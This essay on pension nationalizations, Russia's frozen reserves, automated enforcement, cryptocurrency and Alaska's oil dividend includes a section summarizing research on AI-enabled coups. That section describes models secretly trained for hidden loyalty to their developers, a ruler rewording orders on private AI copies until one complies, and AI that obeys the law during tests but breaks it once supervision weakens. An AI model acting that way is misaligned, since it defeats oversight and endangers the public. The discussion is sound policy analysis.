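In October 2008, during the financial crisis, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that Argentina would take over the savings held by all ten private pension managers. The country's tax revenue was falling and large debt payments were coming due. BNamericas' *International pension association FIAP slams AFJP nationalization plan* (2008) valued the savings at 94.4 billion pesos ($29.3 billion) at the end of September. Kirchner said that rich countries were protecting their banks while Argentina protected its workers and retirees. A month later the Senate passed the bill by 46 votes to 18, according to MercoPress' *Government hails nationalization of pension funds* (2008).

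The Argentine Congress' law *Sistema Integrado Previsional Argentino* (2008) moved all savers into a single pay-as-you-go system and guaranteed them the same treatment as its existing members. About a quarter of Argentina's 40 million people had used the private funds, which then held $23 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Argentina Makes Pension Fund Takeover Official* (2008). The opposition leader Elisa Carrió accused the government of looting pensioners' money. But a political analyst told the Associated Press that the public was arguing more about how the government would use the funds than about who should run them. Savers may already have had little faith in the accounts. Argentina had confiscated about $3.2 billion of pension savings in 2001, shortly before it stopped paying its debts, according to Bloomberg's *Hungary follows Argentina in nightmare* (2010).

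Hungary's government wanted to cut its budget deficit to the European Union's limit of 3 percent of national output. EU rules counted money a state passed to private pension funds as government spending, and in 2010 the EU refused a request from nine members to discount it. Hungary first redirected all new contributions to the state for 14 months. In December 2010 parliament decided to return savers to the state system automatically unless they signed a declaration by January 31. About 3 trillion forint ($14.6 billion) was at stake, according to Total Investor's *Hungary Follows Argentina in Pension-Fund Ultimatum, 'Nightmare' for Some* (2010).

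Members who returned to the state system became entitled to a full state pension instead of 75 percent of one. They got back the investment returns on their contributions, while the state kept the capital. Those who stayed would stop earning a state pension, although their employers would still have to pay 24 percent of their wages into the state system. Since workers paid only 10 percent, about 71 percent of all contributions for those who stayed would have earned no pension. MTI's *A hundred thousand stay in private pension scheme* (2011) reported that only 102,019 of just over three million members, or 3.3 percent, signed to stay.

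The threat of a penalty had to be credible only until the deadline, and the government later withdrew it. From 2013, people who had stayed could again earn a state pension, with a reduction only for the years before October 2010. Someone with 10 of those years in a 40-year career would get 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 94 percent of a full state pension, and would also keep the private account.

Poland's public debt was approaching a legal limit that would have forced the government to cut spending. On February 3, 2014, private pension funds had to cancel 51.5 percent of each member's units and hand over assets of the same value, about 150 billion złoty. Nearly all of these assets were government bonds, which the state then cancelled. ZUS credited each saver with the value of the lost units. New contributions would go only to ZUS unless the saver asked otherwise within four months, and the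 funds could not advertise during that time. About 2.5 million people, roughly 15 percent of members, chose to keep paying into a fund.

Poland's ombudsman, the Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich, received many complaints that the transfer was expropriation. *Konstytucyjne konsekwencje zmian w OFE*, a paper from the Polish free-market think tank FOR, reported objections to the lack of consultation and to how quickly parliament passed the law.

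### The governments' case

The governments had a serious argument that the accounts were costly for the state. When Poland created them in 1999, it did not raise contributions. A worker who earned 1,000 złoty paid in about 195, of which 73 now went to a fund, but ZUS still needed the full 195 for current retirees, so the state borrowed the missing 73. At the end of 2012, the funds held about 54 percent of their assets in government securities, so they were in effect lending roughly 39 of the 73 back to the state, which paid interest on it. According to the Tribunal, the accounts had added 279 billion złoty to public debt by 2012, half of the debt's growth since 1999.

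Fees were also high. Until 2004 some Polish managers kept as much as 10 percent of each contribution. A government review estimated that fees would reduce a worker's savings by about 14 percent over a full career. The funds had earned 8.8 percent a year before fees and 6.6 percent after, while the main ZUS accounts had grown by 6.8 percent. Defenders of Hungary's takeover made a similar case. *The main challenges and risks for social security systems* described the country's private accounts as financially unviable and a threat to the budget.

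High fees justify capping fees more clearly than taking over the funds, and the Polish law did halve the maximum charge on contributions, to 1.75 percent. The argument about debt is stronger, but it depends partly on accounting. If the state takes a government bond worth 100 from a pension fund, cancels it and promises the saver a pension worth 100, official debt falls by 100 although the state owes as much as before. Hungary and Poland both benefited from this accounting. Hungary planned to cancel about 1.5 trillion forint of bonds, according to Professional Pensions' *Hungary private-pension funds keep 102,000 members, cabinet says*. It also planned to spend 780 billion forint of the savings on the state pension deficit in 2011 and 2012, according to the Hungarian government's paper *The reform of the Hungarian pension system*.

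The new pension promise was also easier to break. Foreign investors held 35 percent of Poland's domestic debt in 2012, and a default on only the pension funds' bonds would have alarmed them. A cut in pensions would not count as a default, and foreign lenders might welcome it. The transfer separated savers from the state's other creditors, much as American law separated Native land titles from settlers' deeds.

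### What the courts decided

President Bronisław Komorowski and the ombudsman both challenged the Polish law. The Tribunal ruled in November 2015, 21 months after the transfer, and struck down only the ban on advertising. It held that a pension contribution is a compulsory public payment, like a tax, and that the money stayed public in a private fund because the fund only managed it for a public purpose. Members had contracts with their funds, but the Tribunal considered them contracts in appearance only, since the law fixed all the terms. It also held that the right to divide or inherit an account did not make the money private property.

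This reasoning makes a saver's claim depend on how much control the state initially gave the saver. Parliament had made the accounts compulsory and barred withdrawals, and the Tribunal treated these restrictions as evidence that savers had never owned the money. It distinguished the accounts from voluntary pension plans, which workers fund from their own income and the law left alone. After the ruling, *Wyrok TK w sprawie OFE dla przeciętnego Kowalskiego niewiele zmienia* (Ratusznik and Wacha) quoted a Reuters journalist who concluded that the state could dispose of citizens' savings fairly freely.

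The Tribunal did not examine whether savers had lost money. The ombudsman accepted that the credits at ZUS preserved the value of their claims, but objected that the state had changed the terms without their consent. The judges replied that the constitution guarantees a pension that meets basic needs but not a particular way of paying for it. They added that the state may have a duty to repair a failing system.

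In Hungary, a woman who had kept her account complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the state was confiscating her contributions. She argued that a state promise was less secure than an account, and that she might work abroad and never qualify for a state pension. In *E.B. v. Hungary* (2013), the court unanimously refused to hear the case because her earlier contributions were still in her account, her later ones had earned her a state pension, and European law guaranteed no particular amount. It also noted that her situation resulted from her own choice. Because she had kept her account, the decision did not settle whether Hungary could take the capital of the 97 percent who returned to the state system.

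### Why the savings were easy to take

The accounts were easy to seize, and their owners could do little to resist. The Argentine government had to deal with only ten companies, which could hardly refuse an order from the state that licensed them. In Poland the Tribunal accepted that a professional firm with computerized records could complete the transfer of 150 billion złoty within a few days. Shares and bonds in ordinary investment accounts also pass through a few large intermediaries, and other governments relied on such intermediaries when they froze the reserves of Russia's central bank.

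Savers could not move their money, and could not easily stop contributing because employers deducted contributions before paying wages. Taking bank deposits would have caused a run on the banks, but savers could not run on the pension funds because the funds did not allow withdrawals. The promise of a state pension also delayed any loss. A worker of 35 would not find out for decades whether the promise was worth less than the account, while retirees and taxpayers benefited immediately.

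Investors did react, and Moody's, a credit rating agency, called Hungary's takeover a key factor in downgrading the country's debt. The Centre for Eastern Studies' *Hungary* (2010) predicted that the law would help the budget in the short term but harm public finances in the long term. But the government gained immediately, and higher borrowing costs were too distant and uncertain to deter it.

### Countries that left the accounts alone

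Other countries under similar pressure reduced new payments and left existing balances alone. In 2009 Latvia cut contributions to private accounts from 8 percent of pay to 2 percent. Estonia suspended most payments the same year and later raised them temporarily to make up part of the gap. Both governments had much less debt than Hungary or Poland, so they had less to gain from cancelling bonds. Sweden joined Hungary and Poland in asking the EU to change its accounting rule. It kept its compulsory accounts after the EU refused, but its public finances were far stronger than theirs.

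Chile's accounts were also compulsory, and a handful of companies managed them. During the pandemic, Congress amended the constitution to let savers withdraw up to 10 percent of their balances, or everything if they had very little. It allowed this three times between July 2020 and April 2021, despite the government's objections. Savers took out about $50 billion, and millions emptied their accounts. A pension reform in 2025 kept the accounts and required employers to pay more into them.

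Chile's example shows that governments do not always take over pooled, compulsory pension savings, even though pooling and compulsion make a takeover easier. Chile had moved nearly all new workers into private accounts in the 1980s, so the government had no large pay-as-you-go pension to offer them in exchange. Its public debt was also low. Once savers had withdrawn some of the money, it became harder for any politician to claim that it belonged to the state. However, people who spent their savings will have smaller pensions. Native American landowners faced a similar choice when full title let them sell their plots.

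### What the state promises were worth

The evidence on later pensions is incomplete. Poland's compulsory members were all born in 1969 or later, so the first women among them will not reach the retirement age of 60 until 2029. The exchange has probably not cost them much so far. ZUS raises the credited balances in line with average nominal GDP growth over five years. The cancelled bonds would have paid a little over 4 percent a year, and Poland's nominal GDP has grown faster than that since 2014. But parliament can change the formula before these savers retire.

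Argentina's government changed the rule for raising pensions in 2017, suspended the new rule in 2019 and replaced it again in 2021 and 2024. High inflation also reduced what many pensions could buy. Savers might have done badly even if the private funds had survived, because the funds had invested more than half of their money in government debt, which Argentina restructured in 2020. For Hungarians who returned to the state system, pensions can't be compared with individual accounts, because the state spent their capital or used it to cancel debt, and their pensions now depend on the general formula.

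Full automation would make exchanging shares for a state pension much worse for savers, because pay-as-you-go pensions are funded from wages, which would disappear. Savers would then depend on a legislature to tax the owners of machines and to keep paying out the proceeds, which Alaska's legislature has not always done with its oil dividend. Argentina, Hungary and Poland all offered savers something in return, probably because those savers could vote, and a ruler who did not need their votes could take the shares without promising anything.

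## Russia's frozen reserves and the automation of enforcement

In February 2022, Western governments froze about €300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Unlike savers in Argentina, Hungary and Poland, who could vote but not retaliate, the Russian state had no votes in the European Union, but it had nuclear weapons and could seize Western companies' property on its own territory. The EU has kept its part of the money out of Russia's reach ever since, but has not confiscated it.

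### What an investor owns

Few investors hold shares directly. When a woman in Ohio buys 100 shares through a brokerage app, the company's register of shareholders usually does not change. It lists Cede & Co., the name under which the Depository Trust Company (DTC) holds shares. DTC is the central depository for American securities, and its ledger shows how many of the company's shares each broker has. The broker's ledger shows that 100 of them are hers. Her dividends and voting instructions both pass through this chain.

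Wall Street built this system because brokers could not deliver paper certificates fast enough. In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange began closing on Wednesdays so that they could catch up, and DTC opened five years later. Most trades now change only ledger entries.

In American commercial law, the investor's claim is a "security entitlement", which is a right against her broker plus a proportional interest in the shares the broker holds for its customers. She normally cannot demand anything from DTC. If customers' accounts show 2 million shares but the broker holds only 1.9 million, her interest covers 95 of her 100 shares, and she has to claim the other five from an insurance fund. She could remove the broker and DTC from the chain by asking the company to register her by name, but she would still depend on whoever keeps the company's register.

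Euroclear, a depository based in Brussels, does similar work for investors and central banks around the world. It keeps records of more than €40 trillion of securities, which stay off its balance sheet because they belong to its clients. Cash in a Euroclear account is a debt Euroclear owes the client, like a bank deposit.

### How the freeze worked

On February 28, 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the EU banned transactions involving the reserves of Russia's central bank. Its G7 allies took similar steps. Euroclear and a few other institutions stopped carrying out instructions from the central bank, which lost the use of nearly half its reserves. The bank kept its gold, which was in Russia.

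Most of the frozen securities then turned into cash. When a bond matured, the issuer paid Euroclear, which had to keep the money instead of passing it on as usual. According to RIA Novosti's *Euroclear на конец сентября хранил 204 миллиарда евро российских активов* (2026), Euroclear had €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets on its balance sheet at the end of September 2026. Euronews (2025) put the central bank's assets in the whole EU at €210 billion.

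As the bonds matured, the central bank went from owning securities to being owed money. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) declares that the accumulated cash does not belong to the central bank and is not a sovereign asset. The central bank still owns a claim against the institutions that hold the cash, but it cannot collect. Euroclear earns the interest, and since 2024 the EU has sent most of the resulting profit to Ukraine.

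A freeze therefore costs the owner money even if the full sum is later returned. If money earns 3 percent a year, €200 billion returned without interest is worth €149 billion today if the owner waits ten years, and €111 billion if the wait is twenty.

### Why Europe stopped short of confiscation

Until December 2025 the freeze depended on sanctions that all EU member states had to renew every six months. NV's *EU freezes Russian central bank assets indefinitely* (2025) reported that Hungary or Slovakia could have blocked a renewal and let Moscow recover its cash. Officials also feared that the United States might seek control of the money as part of a peace settlement.

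On December 12 the Council banned any transfer of the assets under Article 122 of the EU treaties, an economic emergency clause that requires only a qualified majority of member states. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) noted that the assets would now stay immobilized even if the sanctions lapsed. The regulation calls the ban temporary and reversible, but provides for lifting it only when Russia has ended the war, paid Ukraine enough to rebuild, and stopped posing a serious risk to Europe's economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argued that the Council had exceeded its powers by using an economic clause for foreign policy.

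The European Commission wanted to go further with a "reparations loan". Euroclear would lend the cash to the EU, which would lend it to Ukraine, and Ukraine would repay it only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would formally keep its claim on Euroclear, but Euroclear would have swapped its cash for a loan that might not be repaid for decades. It might then be unable to pay if a court or peace settlement required it to return the money. Belgium feared it would have to cover the loss and wanted the other governments to share it.

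A week after the transfer ban, the European Council (2025), which brings together the EU's national leaders, agreed instead to lend Ukraine €90 billion that the EU would borrow on the capital markets. IENE's *EU Leaders Will Loan 90 Billion Euros to Ukraine* (2025) attributed the failure of the reparations loan mainly to Belgium's resistance. But Kyiv Post's *EU Council Ends Uncertainty With €90B Loan Decision for Ukraine* quoted the Council's president, António Costa, as saying the EU reserved the right to use the frozen assets to repay the loan.

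The dispute was still in court in late 2026. Russia's central bank had sued Euroclear in Moscow for €200 billion, and in July 2026 the EU changed its rules to help protect the company. According to Kommersant's *Echos* (2026), European courts can now forbid claimants from enforcing Russian judgments outside the EU. In November the central bank asked a Brussels court to send a bailiff to Euroclear's headquarters. The Brussels Times' *Russian Central Bank takes Euroclear to court seeking documents* (2026) reported that the bank wanted evidence that Euroclear had helped shape the new rules.

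The same month, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, warned that transferring the assets elsewhere could bankrupt the company. She said they came to about €185 billion, more than 80 percent of its balance sheet (Moskva 24, *Глава Euroclear Урбен предупредила о риске банкротства из-за передачи активов РФ*, 2026). The rest is therefore worth less than about €46 billion, far too little to repay Russia if the cash were gone.

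The threat of litigation seems to have been the most effective restraint, because the losses would have fallen first on one company, Euroclear, and one country, Belgium. Belgium had a strong reason to object, and the other governments chose not to overrule it. A Moscow court has no power in Brussels, but Russia could try to enforce a judgment against Euroclear's property outside the EU.

Russia could also credibly threaten to retaliate. Its depository held roughly €16 billion for Euroclear's clients, and Russia had already seized European companies' property or forced them to sell it.

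The evidence that Europe's reputation with other investors mattered is weaker. European officials worried that other central banks would leave the euro if their reserves no longer seemed safe. Central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes of gold a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their average in the previous decade, but did not abandon the euro. Concern about reputation also had not prevented the freeze.

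Europe could also borrow the money. At 3 percent interest, borrowing €90 billion costs €2.7 billion a year, a modest price for avoiding the legal risk of taking the reserves. Having another source of money had made Edward I more dangerous to his earlier lenders, but here it protected Russia, because European governments had less to gain from taking its reserves.

Most of these protections come from being a state. An ordinary shareholder cannot seize a foreign company's factories in retaliation, and no government will risk a diplomatic crisis over her account. She depends on the institutions that record and enforce claims in her own country.

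### What changes when AI does the enforcing

A registry is the easiest of these institutions to automate because software already does much of its work. AI could make registers more accurate by catching forged deeds that a busy clerk would miss. But it would also let whoever controls the software change a million entries as easily as one, and alter the logs that would reveal the changes. Owners would be safer if independent organizations kept copies of the register that its controller could not change.

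Banks already carry out government freezes quickly. In February 2022 Canada's government used emergency powers to make banks freeze more than 200 accounts linked to protests by truck drivers, without court orders. In 2024, nearly two years after the banks released the accounts, a judge ruled that the government had acted unlawfully. A government could use AI to search people's payments and messages for signs of disloyalty and freeze millions of accounts at once. A ruling two years later would come too late for people who could not buy food or pay rent in the meantime.

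Automated courts could help small owners. A pensioner who could not afford a long lawsuit might get a decision in an afternoon. But an AI judge might lack the protection from dismissal that English judges gained after 1688. Whoever maintained the AI could retrain it after it ruled against the government, or try many versions on a pending case and install one that gave the ruling they wanted. To make an AI judge independent, the law would have to bar the government from changing it without the consent of an outside body.

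Police and bailiffs enforce court judgments over property, and they sometimes refuse. In October 2008 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, stopped carrying out foreclosure evictions because many tenants had paid their rent and did not know that their landlords had defaulted. He resumed later that month, after winning better safeguards for tenants. His refusal protected tenants but delayed lenders with valid claims, so human discretion does not always favor owners. Automated police would enforce valid claims more consistently, but they would also carry out unjust orders without refusing.

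Automation could also leave victims with nobody to sue. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI warden did the same, the prisoner might have no remedy, because the AI is not a legal person and the state may be immune from lawsuits. If an AI official unlawfully seized a house, the owner could face the same problem.

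The army matters most, because whoever commands it can replace the people or machines that do all the other jobs.

### Rulers and the people who could refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that rulers have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to administer their orders, and workers to keep the economy running. These people can refuse, which limits what a ruler can do. Advanced AI could remove this limit by replacing them.

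The report describes several ways this could lead to a coup. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI loyal to him personally. The leaders of an AI company could secretly train their models to be loyal to them, and governments might then deploy those models without knowing. Or a small group could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons. These coups would not require a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other forces did not intervene.

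People have stopped coups by refusing orders. In August 1991, Soviet hard-liners sent troops into Moscow, but commanders of elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Replacing many officials with copies of one AI model could make an illegal seizure much more likely to succeed. Suppose the seizure needs 100 officials, each of whom has a 5 percent chance of refusing, and a single refusal is enough to stop it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If copies of one AI with the same 5 percent chance of refusing fill all 100 posts and always make the same decision, the chance is 95 percent. Dividing the posts among five independently built models would lower it only to 77 percent.

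Real officials are a weaker safeguard than this calculation implies, because they influence each other and a ruler can often replace the few who refuse. But a ruler cannot be sure beforehand who will obey, and asking could expose the plan. If an AI did the officials' work, he could test an order on a private copy of the AI thousands of times, rewording the order until the copy complied.

Human refusal has also done little to protect owners whom the enforcers did not care about, such as the Cherokee, or owners whose property the state could legally take, such as Poland's pension savers. Replacing human enforcers with obedient machines would have made little difference to them. Owners who now rely on officials to refuse plainly illegal orders would lose more.

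### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building this kind of refusal into AI. A "law-following AI" would serve its user loyally but refuse to break the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which would break the law whenever it expected the benefit to its user to outweigh the consequences of getting caught. Unlike a human official, an AI henchman would not be deterred by the risk of going to prison itself.

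AI can already read statutes and court decisions in ordinary language, so programmers would not have to translate the law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues would require AI agents to pass tests before the government used them in sensitive roles, such as policing or the military. Courts could also cancel regulatory orders issued by agents that did not follow the law. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer legal rules to moral values chosen by an AI company, because the public has more say over the law.

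They are skeptical of banning AI from government altogether, because a ban would give up better public services and could leave a country behind its rivals. Governments may also need trustworthy AI to supervise other AI that people cannot evaluate on their own.

A law-following AI registrar would refuse to delete a land title without a valid legal order, and a law-following AI soldier would refuse to help a president who had lost an election stay in power. In the seizure condition, such refusals would make an illegal seizure harder, but they would not protect an owner from a change in the law. Law-following AI would have carried out Poland's pension transfer and, after *Lone Wolf*, the sale of the Kiowa reservation. Still, a ruler would have to change the law first, which would slow him down and give legislators, judges and voters a chance to stop him.

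The proposal also depends on knowing whether an AI follows the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan argue in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (2025) that before governments give AI agents any power, they must check that the agents will obey the law even when told not to. But O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods often fail and offer no strong guarantee of obedience. Hernandez Delgado adds in *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) that an agent might obey the law during tests and break it once supervision weakens.

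It is also unclear who should do the testing. A president might prefer agents that obey the president, and a developer would be checking its own product, which might have a hidden loyalty. A legislature or court would be more independent, but it would need technical experts and access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The inspectors would also have to keep testing after deployment, because an update could undo the training.

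If inspectors approved a model for police drones, they would need to confirm that every drone runs the approved version. They could compare the digital fingerprint of the approved file with that of the file on each drone, but only if they trusted the drone's hardware to report the fingerprint accurately. If drones failed the check, someone would have to be able to shut them down. A legislature that could certify machines but not stop them would be in much the same position as the Supreme Court when nobody enforced its ruling for the Cherokee.

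### Coins that need no registrar

Cryptocurrencies avoid some of these problems by letting owners keep property on a ledger that no single government or company controls. A Bitcoin owner signs each payment with a private key, which is a secret number. Thousands of computers then check the signature using the owner's related public key and update their copies of the ledger. No bank can freeze the coins, and the police cannot move them without the private key.

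Russia's central bank could have used such a system to put its €200 billion beyond Euroclear's control, but at December 2026 prices it would have needed about a quarter of all the bitcoin in existence.

Cryptographic property largely needs no enforcer for transfers, and some supporters conclude that it needs none at all, but its owner can still be arrested or threatened. In February 2022 American investigators seized more than 94,000 bitcoin, then worth about $3.6 billion, that a hacker had stolen from the Bitfinex exchange. They found the private keys in an encrypted file in a suspect's online storage account. Many people also leave their coins with an exchange, which brings back the custody chain. When the exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, its customers learned that it had used their deposits for other purposes.

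Owners also depend on the people who run the network. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code of an investment fund on Ethereum, another large cryptocurrency network, and took about 3.6 million coins. Most of the network adopted new software that let investors recover the money, which showed that enough users acting together can override the ledger. On Bitcoin, anyone with more computing power than all the other operators combined could keep a person's payments off the ledger, but could not spend that person's coins without forging a signature. A holder of decisive AI could probably acquire that much computing power.

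Forgery is impossible only while nobody can work out a private key from the public one. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company's tests of models it had not yet released had turned up mathematical weaknesses in some cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These weaknesses do not extend to the post-quantum standards of the American standards agency NIST, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but they plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

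The announcement followed several days of conflicting warnings that had unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took it as a strong sign that cryptography was not about to collapse. But the companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that the companies did not say in their statement whether the weaknesses affect it. Bitcoin owners therefore cannot tell from the statement whether their coins are at risk, while the two AI companies and the US government know what the weaknesses are.

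If someone learned to forge Bitcoin signatures, coin owners would be more exposed than bank customers. A bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment because it controls its own ledger, but Bitcoin's computers would accept a forged signature as genuine. The network could adopt a new kind of signature and have owners move their coins to it, but people who had lost their keys couldn't do so. Some Bitcoin developers have proposed freezing old coins that aren't moved in time. The owners of those coins would then depend on a decision by the rest of the network, much as Russia's central bank depends on the Council.

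Even an unforgeable digital signature protects only an entry in a ledger. If a company issued digital tokens representing shares in a factory, whoever controlled the factory would still decide what it made and who received the output, even if no token were ever stolen. Token holders would need a court and police to claim their part. Holders of tokens for land would also need them to remove an occupier.

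Coins such as bitcoin also produce nothing, so under full automation they would buy food or electricity only if the people who controlled the machines and land accepted them. A ruler who seized the machines could leave everyone's coins alone and refuse to accept them as payment.

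## Alaska's oil dividend and states that do not need their workers

People who own no shares or coins could still live on income from assets their government owns. Alaska has tried this on a small scale since 1982, paying nearly every resident a yearly dividend from its sovereign wealth fund. The fund began with oil money and holds shares and other assets. Recipients don't have to work or show that they need the money. They can't sell their right to future dividends, and they lose it if they move away.

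### What the constitution protects

Alaska's voters created the Permanent Fund in 1976 by amending the state constitution. Governor Jay Hammond had proposed it to save some of the oil money for later generations and to keep the government from wasting it. At least 25 percent of the state's mineral royalties, lease payments and similar income must go into the fund's principal. The state can invest the principal but cannot spend it without another amendment, which requires two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters.

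Investment income goes into a separate earnings reserve. The fund's board chair, Jason Brune, pointed out in the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Releases 2025 Annual Report* (2025) that the legislature can spend this reserve by a simple majority.

The fund held $91.9 billion on June 30, 2026, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). About 80 percent was principal, including gains on investments it had not yet sold, and the rest was in the earnings reserve. The fund earned $10.1 billion on its investments that year and received $535 million in mineral royalties, so the dividend now depends much more on financial markets than on oil. The state withdrew $3.8 billion, which the legislature divided between dividends and government services.

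The constitution protects only the dollar amount of the principal. To preserve its purchasing power, the legislature has to add money to it from the earnings reserve. It did not do so that year, although the corporation estimated that inflation-proofing would take $1.5 billion, nearly three times what the royalties brought in. At 2.5 percent inflation, a fixed principal would lose 39 percent of its purchasing power in twenty years.

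State law also contains a formula for the dividend. The formula takes 21 percent of the fund's total net income over five years and divides half of that amount among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4.5 billion in each of the five years, the total would be $22.5 billion, and 620,000 people would get about $3,800 each. Residents would have received about that much under the formula in 2025 and 2026, but the state paid a basic dividend of $1,000 in both years.

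### The 2016 veto

Alaska followed the formula for more than thirty years. Then oil prices collapsed, leaving the state with a large budget deficit. In 2016 the legislature set aside an estimated $1.362 billion for dividends, and Governor Bill Walker used his veto to cut that amount to $695.65 million. Each eligible Alaskan received $1,022, about half what they had expected. The Associated Press (2017) reported that Walker later called the veto his most difficult decision as governor but said it was necessary to ensure future dividends.

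State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued. Under the 1976 amendment, the fund's income goes into the state's general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". The plaintiffs argued that the dividend formula was such a law, so the money had to be available for dividends every year and the governor could not veto it.

The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). The state constitution generally bars reserving revenue for a particular purpose, because its framers wanted each year's legislature and governor to weigh every use of public money against the others. The 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund. The court found no sign in the amendment's wording, the legislative debates or the newspapers of the time that voters had also meant to exempt the fund's income. It concluded that the dividend "must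 compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs".

The dividend formula remains in statute, but Alaskans cannot sue for the amount it sets. The House, the Senate and the governor all have to approve the payment every year, and overriding a veto takes 45 of the 60 legislators. This makes the dividend easy to cut, because nobody gets one if politicians can't agree. The principal is hard to spend because that would take a constitutional amendment, and without one the money stays in the fund.

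### Competing with schools

Since the ruling, the dividend has depended on each year's budget negotiations. The dividend figures for 2022 onward are from the Juneau Empire and the Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $2,072 | none |
| 2016 | $1,022 | none |
| 2022 | $3,284 | about $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | none |
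| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | none |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest ever, according to KYUK's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). Someone who qualified every year from 1982 to 2024 received $52,831 in total, according to the Permanent Fund Dividend Division.

A budget shortfall can explain the 2016 veto but not the small dividend in 2026. War in Iran had pushed oil above $100 a barrel and brought the state hundreds of millions of dollars in unexpected revenue. Governor Mike Dunleavy wanted to pay the full formula amount, although this would also have required drawing on the state's savings. The House first approved $1,500 per person, but the final budget paid $1,000, which cost $318 million less, according to Alaska Legislative Finance Division records. Lawmakers added $200 in energy relief and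 directed most of the windfall to schools, infrastructure and other programs. The House passed the budget by 21 votes to 19, according to the Miami Herald's *Alaska House approves operating budget, setting up final Senate vote*.

Brad Keithley, who campaigns against cuts to the dividend, estimates that Alaskans received $1.8 billion less in 2026 than the formula would have given them. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, quotes the economist Matthew Berman, who called such cuts "the most regressive tax ever proposed". A family of four that gets $2,800 less per person loses $11,200, which is 28 percent of a $40,000 income but less than 3 percent of a $400,000 income. But poorer families also depend more on public schools and services, so some may gain more from the spending than they lose from the cuts.

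Berman and Random Reamey estimated in 2016 that the dividend kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or about 2 to 3 percent of the population, above the poverty line each year. The dividend seems to have had little effect on work. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of other states that had followed similar trends before 1982. They found no change in the share of people with jobs, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggested that people spent their dividends locally, which created jobs and offset any reduction in the number of people who wanted to work.

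In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a final payment of $10,000, as Stone (2026) reported in *Best solution to Alaska's PFD 'gorilla' is to end the program*. At 5 percent interest, receiving $1,000 a year forever is worth $20,000 today. The offer would therefore be fair only to someone who thought the state had roughly a 5 percent chance of abolishing the dividend each year. At the formula amount of $3,800 a year, a perpetual dividend would be worth $76,000. Alaskans elected Jonathan Kreiss-Tomkins instead in November.

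### The intelligence curse

In 2025 Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (the blogger L Rudolf L from the debate over capital and ambition) argued that governments living on income from AI would neglect their people. They called this "the intelligence curse", after the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often serve their citizens badly. In their account, governments pay for schools, roads and fair courts partly because productive citizens pay more tax. A government funded by oil has less reason to do this, and one funded by AI would have even less. Oil states still need soldiers, officials and some workers to run the wells, and they have to prepare for the oil to run out. AI could do the work of all these people, and it would not run out.

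Drago and Laine acknowledge that oil states differ widely. They cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of just over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Automated surveillance and armed drones could remove that threat.

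Alaska is a mild test of the argument, because its government earns little from its workers. It abolished its income tax in 1980 and has no statewide sales tax, so a family that moves there for work adds to the cost of schools but pays the state very little. The legislature still spends heavily on schools, which suggests that votes can replace taxes as a reason to look after people. But the federal government, which does tax workers, provided about $4.5 billion of the state's $12.8 billion budget for 2027.

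### Oil and democracy

Votes would offer less protection if income from AI also weakened democracy. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-exporting countries tended to be less democratic than similar countries without oil. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued that oil might not be the cause, since badly governed countries may come to depend on it because they fail to develop other industries. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they compared each country with its own past and found no general tendency for resource wealth to strengthen dictatorship.

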